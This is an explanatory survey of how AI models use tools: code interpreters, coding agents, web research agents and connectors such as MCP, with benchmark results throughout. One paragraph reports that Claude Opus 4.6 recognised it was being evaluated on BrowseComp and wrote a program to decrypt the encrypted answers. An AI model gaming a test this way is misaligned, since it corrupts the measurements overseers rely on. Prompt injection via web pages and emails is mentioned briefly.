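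The evidence is strong for this kind of task, which a few lines of Python can solve once someone has understood it, but weaker for the broader claim in the title. "OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and random circuits are a narrow sample of such problems. The researchers didn't run the control on the two frontier models, and they expect the depth at which models fail to vary by task.

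### When the first program is usually wrong

In both of those experiments, the main difficulty was carrying out the steps. Checking a guess matters more when the model can't get the program right at the first attempt, as with formal proofs. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every logical step of a proof. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 tasks from 24 advanced textbooks and courses. Experts stated each theorem in Lean, and the model has to write the proof, usually after building definitions and intermediate results that Lean's library, Mathlib, doesn't contain. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, solved 281 of the tasks, and its accepted proofs had a median length of 300 lines.

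The researchers first gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash the full text of the 230 tasks with a single blank, but no tools and no chance to revise their answers. The models solved 6 and 3 tasks respectively. With the agent loop and its tools, they solved 163 and 148. Because this comparison changes both the tools and the chance to revise, the researchers then kept the loop and removed individual tools on a fixed set of 72 problems. The REPL runs a fragment of Lean and prints the result, the build service compiles the whole submission, and Loogle searches Mathlib.

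| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All, in three separate runs | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| All but the REPL | 36 | 45 |
| All but Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| All but the build service | 24 | 39 |
| Neither REPL nor build service | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Repeated runs differ by a problem or two, so the small changes in the second and third rows mean little. Either way of running Lean was enough for the models to find most of the solutions, although Gemini did a good deal worse without the build service. With no way of running Lean, both models lost nearly all of their solutions.

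They also found substitutes for the missing tools. Without the build service, GPT-5.6 Sol reconstructed the build command through the REPL on 26 of the 72 problems. Without Loogle, it looked through files instead, and its median number of file reads per run rose from about 7 to 55. Arnal and colleagues therefore describe their experiment as removing particular tools, not the abilities those tools provide.

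Running Lean helped the models much more than having the textbook did. The models could normally consult the textbook's own proof. In a separate comparison on all 341 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 with the textbook and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 and 133. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers attributed this to how much mathematics the models already know. The models could recall or work out an argument, but they needed Lean's error messages to turn it into a proof that the kernel would accept.

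### From a sandbox to a terminal

The 2023 interpreter started each conversation with an almost empty disk, whereas a programmer's machine already holds a project, perhaps with thousands of files that depend on one another. To work on the project, the programmer types commands into a window called a terminal, and a program called a shell carries them out. A harness can pass a model's commands to a shell just as it passes a program to Python.

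On a working machine, the model can also search and edit existing files, and its changes are still there the next day. It can install packages of code that other people have written, so it doesn't have to write its own routine for, say, calculating distances on an ellipsoid. It can run the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the rest of the code still works. Version control, usually Git, records each set of changes, so the model can see what it altered and undo an edit that made things worse.

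SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests this kind of work. It contains 2,294 problems drawn from 12 Python projects. Each problem is based on a real bug report or feature request that a person later resolved. The model receives the report or request and the project's code as it stood before the fix. To succeed, its change must pass tests that failed before the fix without breaking others that already passed.

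*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tests how much the design of a model's tools affects its performance. GPT-4 Turbo attempted the same subset of 300 problems from the benchmark in three setups. When it was given files picked out by a search program and had to write the fix in one go, it solved 2.7 per cent. With an ordinary Linux shell, it solved 11.0 per cent. With SWE-agent, which adds a set of commands designed for language models to the shell, it solved 18.0 per cent.

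SWE-agent displayed files 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. Its edit command replaced a range of lines and showed the result, but rejected any edit that broke Python's syntax. The score dropped to 10.3 per cent without the edit command, and to 15.0 per cent when only the syntax check was removed. Showing whole files gave 12.7 per cent, because irrelevant text fills the context window, and showing only 30 lines gave 14.3 per cent. A search command that stepped through results one by one, as a person might in a text editor, gave 12.0 per cent, below the 15.7 per cent scored with no special search command. The model tended to look at every match until it used up its budget or context window.

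When the model worked well, it usually began by writing a small script to reproduce the bug or by searching for the code responsible. After that it mostly alternated between editing the code and running it. An attempted edit had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2 per cent after one failed edit.

Good design seems to matter less for newer models, although the evidence is indirect. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, the later mini-SWE-agent provides only Bash, a standard shell, and lets the model compose its own commands for finding, editing and running code. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on all 341 of their proof tasks, and it solved 211 in their own simple loop and 218 in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. The difference was two percentage points, compared with the seven that special commands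 made for GPT-4 Turbo, though on very different work.

### Coding scores from 2024 to 2026

SWE-agent solved 12.5 per cent of the full SWE-bench in May 2024, up from a previous best of 3.8 per cent. In August that year OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had checked for fairness. By early 2026 the best score on this easier-to-grade set was 80.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only six points in six months, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the set.

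Part of the trouble was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The projects are public, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word for at least some tasks. Some tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The rise from 12.5 to 80.9 therefore reflects better models and harnesses, but also an easier set of problems and some memorisation. These figures alone don't show how much each contributed, though the improvement is far too large to come only from memorisation.

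Newer benchmarks are harder and change more often. Terminal-Bench includes tasks beyond bug fixes, such as configuring networks, analysing data and finding security weaknesses. Each task has its own isolated environment, a human-verified solution and tests. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 tasks inspired by problems from real workflows. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions between May 2025 and August 2026, the last of which, 4.0, has 66 tasks. For 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team set an eight-hour limit per task and dropped two tasks that every model in the latest generation solved every time.

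OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 37.3 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-6 Astra solved 57.9 per cent. Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 44.5 per cent in the same table, but 33.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 3.0 about a month earlier. The tasks and time limits changed between the two versions, and the settings may have too.

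The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8 per cent on DeepSWE, another test of coding agents, almost level with GPT-6 Astra's 74.1, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 19.1, about a third of Astra's result. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 49.1 per cent for that model on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 42.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The best scores on the newest tests are lower than those on SWE-bench Verified a year earlier because test designers have kept replacing tasks that models can do.

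### One tool in place of many

Code execution is often called a general tool because it can replace any specific tool whose output can be computed from information already in the sandbox. Toolformer had a calculator and a calendar as separate tools. Python covers both, along with currency sums, file conversion and the distance between airports. Gao and colleagues give a rough measure of the advantage. Earlier researchers gained 2.3 points on GSM8K by adding a calculator to Codex's written reasoning, while having Codex write programs instead gained 6.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's reconstructed build command is a more recent example of code execution standing in for a specific tool.

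Specific tools can still be worth having. Gemini lost about a third of its solutions without the build service, and on problems it solved both with and without the REPL, it typically spent 1.84 times as much without it. A shell also creates a permission problem that a narrow function doesn't, because allowing one command may mean allowing almost any.

Other functions can't be replaced by code alone. `get_flight_arrival`, for example, returns a fact stored on someone else's computer. A model in the 2023 interpreter could write a correct request to the flight service, but the request would fail because the sandbox had no internet access. Arnal and colleagues also cut off network access, so that models couldn't look up solutions. In both cases the harness imposed the limit, so a more capable model would have had no network access either.

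Even with an open network, the model needs credentials, the passwords and keys a service uses to control who can read or change its data. The passenger's booking is behind a login. The model may know exactly how to submit a claim to the airline's system, but the system will reject it unless someone has given the model credentials showing that it acts for the passenger.

The other limit concerns tasks with no automatic check. An interpreter reports when a program crashes, and Lean reports when a proof has a gap. In AutoformBench, models' final statements about whether they had succeeded matched the grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, which isn't surprising because they could compile the proof first. Most software gives weaker signals. About half of SWE-agent's failures on the 300 problems were fixes that didn't properly address the issue or were too narrow, and such code can run without errors.

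Even a test suite checks only what its authors thought to write down. In 35.5 per cent of the problems that OpenAI audited, the tests required some detail of the original fix, such as a function named `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. A program can confirm that the passenger's claim letter contains a booking reference and the figure €400, but it can't test whether the letter will get the airline to pay.

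## Web search and research agents

The amount in the passenger's letter depends on a law as well as a distance. A model can't calculate whether the EU has changed the law, so it has to look that up. A research agent is a model that searches and reads the web over many steps and then writes an answer with sources.

One way that knowledge fixed at training fails is that facts change. In *Inside the EU's bittersweet deal to update air passenger rights*, Leal (2026) calls the reform that the European Parliament approved in July the first overhaul of those rights in 22 years. A model's training data may therefore contain two decades of pages that agree on the old rules, which makes the model as confident in those rules after the law changes as it was before.

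The other is that the model never reliably learned a fact that few pages mention, such as the depth of a particular monitor's stand. A model with a later cutoff will probably have learned about the reform, but it may still not have learned the stand's depth.

### One search or many

The simplest approach is to search once before the model answers. Software sends the user's question to a search engine and puts the best passages into the context window, and the model writes an answer from them. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It works well when one page answers the question roughly as the user worded it, but the model can't search again if the first search doesn't find the information it needs.

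A research agent chooses each search in the light of the earlier ones. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REDSearcher*, a paper on training such agents, write the history after t steps as

hₜ = (q, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where q is the question, each a is an action such as a search, and each o is what came back. The model picks the next action aₜ after reading all of hₜ. This is the ordinary agent loop with web tools attached. The REDSearcher agent has five tools: a Google search that returns titles, addresses and short extracts, a page reader that summarises a page with a stated goal in mind, a Python sandbox, Google Scholar and Google Maps.

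Chu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of a search question to how many separate pages the answer needs and how tightly the clues depend on each other. In a simple chain, each answer leads to the next, as when the agent finds a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. Their harder example asks for the 1990 gangster film whose director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. The agent has to find a film, a director and an actress that fit together, and a wrong guess about one undermines the others.

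They estimate the work as roughly N · d^(k+1), where N is the number of steps, d is the number of candidates at each step, and k (the treewidth) measures how many unknowns the agent must keep track of at once. For a chain, k is 1, and for the film question it is 2. With ten candidates per step, the chain has 100 combinations at each step and the film question has 1,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because a single good page can answer the whole question. An article about *The Godfather Part III* would probably mention the director, the daughter and her role together, in which case one search is enough.

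### Has the EU amended Regulation 261/2004?

Suppose the passenger asks a research agent this question in early December 2026, about three weeks after the flight. The agent first splits the question into parts. It has to find out whether an amendment exists, from what date it applies to flights, and whether it changes the three-hour threshold or the €400 due for a flight of 1,504 km.

A model with outdated knowledge might then search for "EU new four-hour delay threshold" and find pages like Travel Tomorrow's article on the European Commission's abandoned proposal. A neutral query such as "Regulation 261/2004 amended 2026" is more likely to turn up the outcome.

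Search results contain only a title and a line or two, so the agent opens the promising pages and extracts what is relevant to each part of the question. In the European Parliament's summary of the reform, it finds that the threshold and the amounts are unchanged. It can't confirm the date from the summary, because Parliament published it in July, before the act was signed.

The pages give different dates for the reform's entry into force. The law firm Mamo TCV expected August 2027. SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) gives 22 October 2026, with most of the new rules applying from 23 October 2027. Considering what each author could have known is a better way to choose between the dates than counting the pages that support each one. Mamo TCV was forecasting after the Council's approval in July, while SkyRefund updated its page on the day the law entered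 into force.

SkyRefund is a claims company with a commercial interest in the subject, so a careful agent searches again. It can now look up the new act in EUR-Lex by its number, 2026/2202, which it didn't have when it wrote its first query. A system that retrieves only once could not run this second search.

The agent can now answer that the EU has amended the regulation but the old rules still apply to a flight in November 2026, so the passenger can claim €400 unless the airline proves extraordinary circumstances. It cites the act for the dates and stops, because it has answered every part of the question.

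A chat-only model with a 2025 cutoff would miss the amendment, but an agent that searches too little can apply it too early. The amendment requires airlines to send passengers claim instructions within four days of the end of a disrupted journey. An agent that found this rule but not the date it applies from might tell this passenger that the airline had already broken it.

### From WebGPT to Deep Research

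OpenAI built an early research agent in 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, find text on a page, and save quotations. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the saved quotations, with references.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 browsing sessions by people. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two answers, and trained a second model to predict those choices. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model rated highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted answer on Reddit, where most of the questions came from, 69 per cent of the time.

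The references were there partly to spare the judges from researching every answer themselves. Nakano and colleagues saw a risk that a capable model could learn to pick quotations that judges find convincing, whether or not the quotations fairly represent the evidence.

OpenAI added browsing to ChatGPT with the plugins of March 2023, again through Bing. It disabled the feature in July because ChatGPT sometimes displayed the full text of pages in ways OpenAI had not intended, and restored it in September. The 2023 version typically made a few searches and wrote a short answer within a minute or so.

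Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, took 5 to 30 minutes to produce a long report with citations. It ran on a version of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that required a browser and Python, so its training included following a lead, abandoning it and trying another. Google had launched a product with the same name in December 2024.

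Searches of this length run into the limit of the context window. REDSearcher averages about 90 tool calls per question, and the pages it opens soon fill the window. When the history passes a set length, the harness deletes all past searches and results, keeps the question, and lets the model start again. This raised REDSearcher's score on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, from 42.1 to 57.4 per cent. The agent loses everything it had learned, but it also gets more attempts, which may account for much of the gain. OpenAI has introduced a less drastic method for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding agent. The model keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier ones.

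By 2026, research is often one step in a longer task. OpenAI advertises that Astra can research a subject online and then draft a summary in the user's email or document editor.

### BrowseComp

Most of the scores that developers publish for web research come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 short-answer questions that Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *BrowseComp* (2025). The question writers started from a fact and described it through clues that are easy to check but hard to search for. One example asks for a paper from a language-technology conference held between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied as an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author did so at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone can confirm the answer in a few minutes, but finding it could mean checking the authors' backgrounds for thousands of papers.

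The question writers checked that the models available to them failed each question and that five simple Google searches did not show the answer on the first page of results. When other question writers tried to solve the problems without AI, they gave up on 70.8 per cent after two hours. Their answers to the problems they solved matched the official ones 86.4 per cent of the time. The mismatches may be their own mistakes, but some official answers could be wrong or not the only correct ones, so the highest possible score may be somewhat below 100 per cent.

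| System | Browsing | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 1.9 |
| o1 | no | 9.9 |
| Deep Research | yes | 51.5 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 90.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 91.5 |

The first four scores are from the launch in April 2025. Chu and colleagues list the scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI published the last two in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8 per cent, which is in the same range, so the test no longer separates the best models well.

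Giving GPT-4o a browser added only 1.3 points. The model o1, with no browser, scored eight points higher than GPT-4o with one, presumably because it could reason from the clues to something it had already learned. Deep Research had access to the same web as GPT-4o but was better at searching it. Chu and colleagues report a similar contrast among small models. Qwen3-VL, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored 0.2 per cent on BrowseComp when they ran it as an agent with their tools. Their own model of the same size, which also reads images but was trained to search, scored 31.2 per cent.

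Training a model to search requires many questions that it can't answer from memory. To train REDSearcher, Chu and colleagues generated such questions automatically from Wikipedia and linked web pages. They threw out any question that a model answered correctly without tools, and kept only those that a strong agent solved at least once. People given half an hour per question solved 47 per cent. Reinforcement learning on such questions raised REDSearcher's BrowseComp score from 39.4 to 42.1 per cent and reduced its average number of tool calls from 100.6 to 90.1.

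The image-reading version still had trouble deciding when to stop, and it sometimes kept searching after it had found the right evidence. On the harder tests, many of its attempts came close to the 30-turn limit, where the harness forced it to answer.

A BrowseComp score can also include answers that the model remembered. Chu and colleagues therefore ran REDSearcher and its competitors with and without tools. REDSearcher came last without tools but was among the best of its size with them. Several competitors answered a fair number of questions without tools, and the researchers suggest that these models had either learned more in training or seen some of the test material. REDSearcher also scored 80.1 per cent on GAIA, a set of practical research questions, against 76.7 for GPT-5.

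They conclude that the gap between the two runs measures search skill better than the final score does. The gap does expose reliance on memory, but a model with little stored knowledge has more room to improve, so a large gap can reflect missing knowledge as well as good searching. OpenAI gives only one BrowseComp score for GPT-6 Astra, so how much tools improve its score is unknown.

### Shopping with and without search

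Shopping questions are a good way to test agents on rarely repeated facts, because there are many products and their specifications are scattered. In *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), experts and annotators at the technology company ByteDance assembled 145 shopping questions with lists of suitable products. In one question, a customer wants a gaming monitor that connects to a PlayStation, a PC and a MacBook, works in strong afternoon sun, rotates to vertical, and fits on a desk 60 cm deep.

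The researchers ran each model five times with and without a search engine and two page-reading tools. Recall is the share of suitable products that the model named, and precision is the share of its suggestions that were suitable.

| Model | Recall, no tools (%) | Recall, tools (%) | Precision, no tools (%) | Precision, tools (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.7 | 12.7 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 3.8 |
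| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 9.3 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0 | 16.4 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 26.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 22.5 |

Without tools, recall ranged from 5.7 to 16.0 per cent across the nine setups tested, and was below 10 per cent in four of them. (The paper's discussion gives a range of 1 to 3 per cent in one place, which doesn't match its results.) Search raised recall in every setup, to between 12.7 and 26.9 per cent. Precision mostly changed by one or two percentage points.

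So search helped the models find more candidates but did little to help them reject bad ones. Human experts had slightly lower recall than GPT-5 with tools, at 24.6 per cent, but about three times its precision, at 38.5 per cent. Even the experts' scores look low, which suggests that the official lists are strict or incomplete. Tou and colleagues also removed questions that most of the tested agents answered correctly, so the scores understate how well models would do on everyday shopping.

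The number of tool calls didn't determine the benefit. GPT-5.2 made nearly twice as many as GPT-5 and gained slightly less. A model can search a field better when it knows the field. In the monitor example, Gemini 2.5 Pro made one broad search, opened one Amazon page, and ruled out the product because its stand was too deep for the desk. GPT-5 took about forty steps, and its first query named a specific Acer monitor, although the customer had mentioned no brand. The name must have come from GPT-5's parameters, and GPT-5 then used the search to check whether the monitor had the right sockets.

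Search helped much less with needs the customer hadn't stated. In 48 of the questions, the experts had planted a hazard, such as a customer who wants to use steel baking pans in a microwave. ChatGPT's Deep Research gave an adequate warning in 37.9 per cent of these cases and GPT-5 in 36.7 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent for the experts. Current models surely have the fact about metal in microwaves stored in their parameters, so they failed by not applying it.

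### When search makes estimates worse

Search can also replace a good guess with a bad one. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who score as extremely conscientious on a personality test. In a side experiment, four models answered up to 25 questions from each of four datasets, with and without web search. When search was available, each model decided whether to use it, up to five times per question.

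The answer with search was more accurate than the answer without it in only 39.8 per cent of cases. If search made no difference, a result this lopsided would be unlikely (p = 0.009). The median error rose by 140 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that comparison used 32 questions and the difference could be due to chance.

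Hobor and colleagues suggest that search interferes with models that already know a subject well and helps those that don't. Their figures only partly support this. On the full set of 400 questions, without search and at the same low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet's median error was 79.6 per cent of the true value and GPT-5.2's was 70.6 per cent, so Sonnet doesn't seem to have been better informed. The results by subject don't fit the explanation either. The models were weakest on American health data, where their own knowledge should have been easiest to improve on, yet search did the most harm there, winning only 25 per cent of the comparisons.

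The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. The researchers chose statistics that someone could calculate from the raw data but that no published source stated word for word. A search for how many Germans are extremely conscientious may return a national average or a figure from a different questionnaire. A model that adopts that figure replaces its rough estimate with a precise number that measures something else. Search did the least harm on health statistics by country (a 47 per cent win rate) and on pay and jobs (44 per cent), where public web pages often carry close matches.

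The experiment is small, and Hobor and colleagues call it preliminary. They planned it for six models but report on four, all of which have since been superseded. The experiment still shows that having search available doesn't guarantee a better answer. Access to Wikipedia had a similar but milder effect on HotpotQA in the ReAct experiments.

Search helps most when a page answers the exact question, such as when a regulation takes effect, and the model can recognise that page. It is riskier when the web has only answers to similar questions. A model can reduce the risk by making its own estimate first, then checking whether the figure it finds uses the same population, year and definition. If it doesn't, the figure is at most a reason to adjust the estimate. The same habit helps when an agent searches a company's private files, where an old draft can look much like the final version.

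### Wrong citations, bad pages and leaked answers

A citation is useful only if the cited page supports the claim. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues compared statements in models' medical answers with the sources cited for them. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30 per cent of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

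Sometimes the model cites the wrong page altogether. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), the journalism researchers Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools got more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries wrong. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the error rates may have fallen, but neither kind of error is obvious to a reader who doesn't open the link.

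Longer research doesn't necessarily produce better-supported answers. In ShoppingComp, ChatGPT's Deep Research found more of the suitable products than GPT-5 did, but only 83.1 per cent of the reasons it gave for its choices were valid, compared with 92.4 per cent for GPT-5. Tou and colleagues think combining so much evidence weakens the link between each claim and its source. The two systems may also have run on different models, which could explain some of the difference.

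A model can cite a page accurately and still be wrong if the page itself is wrong. Travel Tomorrow wrote that passengers have been able to claim for delays of more than three hours since 2004, but the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that this right dates from the Sturgeon judgment. An agent that relied on the news page would repeat its error with an accurate citation.

False news stories pose a more serious version of this problem. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests leading chatbots with questions based on false claims. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the chatbots repeated the claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year before. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search, which lets chatbots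 answer questions about recent events but exposes them to sites that publish propaganda. NewsGuard words some of its questions to elicit the false answer, so the 35 per cent figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. Web pages can also contain prompt injections.

Research agents are also harder to test because the answers to some tests are on the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han and colleagues found that search agents came across copies of the test, with the answers, for about 3 per cent of questions on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. The copies were on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. When the team blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 per cent.

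BrowseComp's designers encrypted the questions and answers to try to prevent this. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model got around the encryption on two of the 1,266 questions. After long and fruitless searches, it guessed that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the published decryption method, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. On nine other questions, it came across answers that had leaked onto the open web, mostly in research papers. These eleven questions are 0.9 per cent of the test, so leaks on that scale would explain very little of the rise from 51.5 to 91.5 per cent.

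## Connectors to email, documents and business software

Web search can show that the old EU rules still apply to the passenger's flight, but it can't find the booking reference, which is in an email that only the passenger can open. A connector, an authorised link to someone's private account or business software, lets the model read that email. The passenger could also paste the email into a chat, but a connector can let the model act for them too, for example by sending a message from their address.

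### How a model gets into a mailbox

Many connectors rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to act in another service without giving it a password. With Gmail, it works roughly like this:

1. The passenger picks Gmail in the assistant's settings. The assistant opens Google's own sign-in page and passes on a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The passenger signs in and agrees. Google then issues an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key. The token has a scope, which sets out what its holder may do, such as read messages but not send them.
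3. The model generates a tool call, for example a search for messages from the airline. The harness attaches the token and sends the request to Google.
4. Google checks the token, searches that passenger's mailbox and returns the matches.
5. The harness adds the messages to the context window.

A connector call runs with the user's own permissions. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can access only what the connected Google account can already open, and Anthropic gives the same rule for Claude.

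The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a connector standard that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support, has authorisation rules that narrow access further. An assistant should request only the scopes, or permissions, it needs for the current task. If a later call needs more, the service rejects it with an error that names the missing scope. The assistant can then ask the user to approve a token with wider access and try again, though only a few times. Each service must also refuse tokens meant for a different one, so a stolen calendar token can't open a payroll system.

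In a workplace, administrators also control what ChatGPT can do. The ChatGPT administrator decides which actions it offers, and the Google administrator, who may be a different person, decides which scopes Google will grant it. If the ChatGPT administrator turns on editing but the Google administrator hasn't approved the scope for it, an employee may be able to open a spreadsheet through ChatGPT but get an error when trying to change it.

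### Reading, drafting and sending

A call that only reads doesn't change the user's data. A bad search usually causes nothing worse than a wrong answer, although a prompt injection in an email could make the model leak what it has read. A call that drafts creates something new, such as a reply to an email, but the user still sees it before the recipient does. A call that writes takes effect at once, for example by sending the email, updating a customer's record or deleting a file.

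Anthropic's Gmail connector at first let Claude read emails but not create, send or modify them, according to Anthropic. Cloud Wars reported that by August 2026 Claude could draft, send, reply to and forward emails, and create and delete calendar events. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, Claude asks for approval by default before it shares, moves or trashes a file in Google Drive, but on company plans the owner can let members skip this step.

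Users disagreed about whether they wanted this. TechRadar quoted one who objected that "sending the email was never the hard part". The objection is partly fair for a compensation claim, because finding the right details takes much longer than sending the email.

### From the retrieval plugin to a shared protocol

OpenAI released the code for a retrieval plugin alongside its first plugins in March 2023. The plugin searched a user's or company's own files, notes and emails, and developers had to run it themselves. It turned each snippet of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and stored the embeddings in a database. When the user asked a question, the plugin embedded the question too and added the snippets with the closest embeddings to the chat. A question about a flight to Berlin could find an itinerary that never uses the word "flight".

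The retrieval plugin could not change anything outside the chat. OpenAI considered data authorisation and privacy the main risk and told developers to load only content they had the right to share.

A company that wanted to use the same files in another assistant generally had to build another link. Connecting each of six assistants to each of fifty services this way would take 6 × 50 = 300 links. If all of them support one common interface, 6 + 50 = 56 pieces of software are enough, one for each assistant and service.

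In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting AI models to data sources. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source had until then required its own custom implementation. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic. The company also published ready-made MCP servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

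Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the host as the application a person uses, such as a desktop assistant. The host holds the conversation, coordinates the model and enforces the user's consent. A server is a program that makes a service available, such as a mailbox or a sales database, and it can run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server.

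Suppose the passenger has connected an assistant to Gmail and to a flight-data service. The host has two clients. It collects the tool definitions from both servers and puts them in the context window, much as a developer did by hand for `get_flight_arrival`. When the model requests a search of the mailbox, the Gmail client sends its server a message like this (simplified, with an invented tool name):

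```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_messages",
    "arguments": {"query": "Barcelona Berlin November 2026"}
  }
}
```

The flight-data server doesn't receive this request or the emails that come back. But the model reads the results from both servers, so it could copy a line from an email into a flight query.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol changed how a server gets input from the user (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server sometimes needs an answer before it can finish, such as confirmation that a query is allowed to delete data. The server now replies that it needs input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. The revision also removed the sessions that tied a client to a particular connection, so any copy of a server can handle any request. A server that has to keep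 track of something between calls, such as a half-written draft, can return an identifier for the model to include in its next call.

Even with a common interface, someone has to write each server, and the MCP team reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

Anthropic's competitors adopted its Model Context Protocol (MCP). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI added MCP to its toolkit for building agents. ChatGPT also gained connectors in 2025. Beebom's *ChatGPT Can Now Access Your Gmail and Record Meetings* lists Gmail, Google Drive, Dropbox and HubSpot among them, and reports that business customers could attach their own MCP servers. Google now offers MCP servers for Gmail, Drive and Calendar. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation,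 a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

At that point, the Model Context Protocol (2025) team counted 10,000 active servers and 97 million downloads a month of its software kits. By July 2026, monthly downloads of the main kits were close to half a billion. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so these numbers are a poor measure of how many people use connectors. A figure from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, is better evidence of use. Agents made nearly 20 per cent of the interactive queries it received each month.

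### Copying the data or querying it live

The retrieval plugin searched a copy of the user's documents, while the Gmail search above searches the mailbox itself. Both approaches are still in use. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes "synced" connectors, which copy a company's outside data into a searchable index, and "federated" ones, which use MCP to fetch data when someone asks for it. According to Bhatia's *Federated Copilot connectors* (2026), the federated kind became generally available to administrators in May 2026, and the first services included HubSpot, Notion and the credit-rating company Moody's.

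An index doesn't include changes made since its last update. If a salesperson closes a deal at noon and the connector last checked at eleven, the assistant will describe the deal as open. A live query returns the current record, which also matters for share prices and recently rescheduled flights.

Copying also complicates access rights. Microsoft stores a list of permitted readers with each copied item, so a search shows the item only to people who can open the original. But the connector checks for changes only periodically, so someone who lost access this morning might still find the item until the next check. With a live query, the service applies the user's current permissions.

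OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that a user who disconnects an account doesn't remove an indexed copy that the company manages. Restricting what ChatGPT can do directly in an app also doesn't necessarily restrict what it retrieves from that copy, so an administrator who wants both limits has to set them separately.

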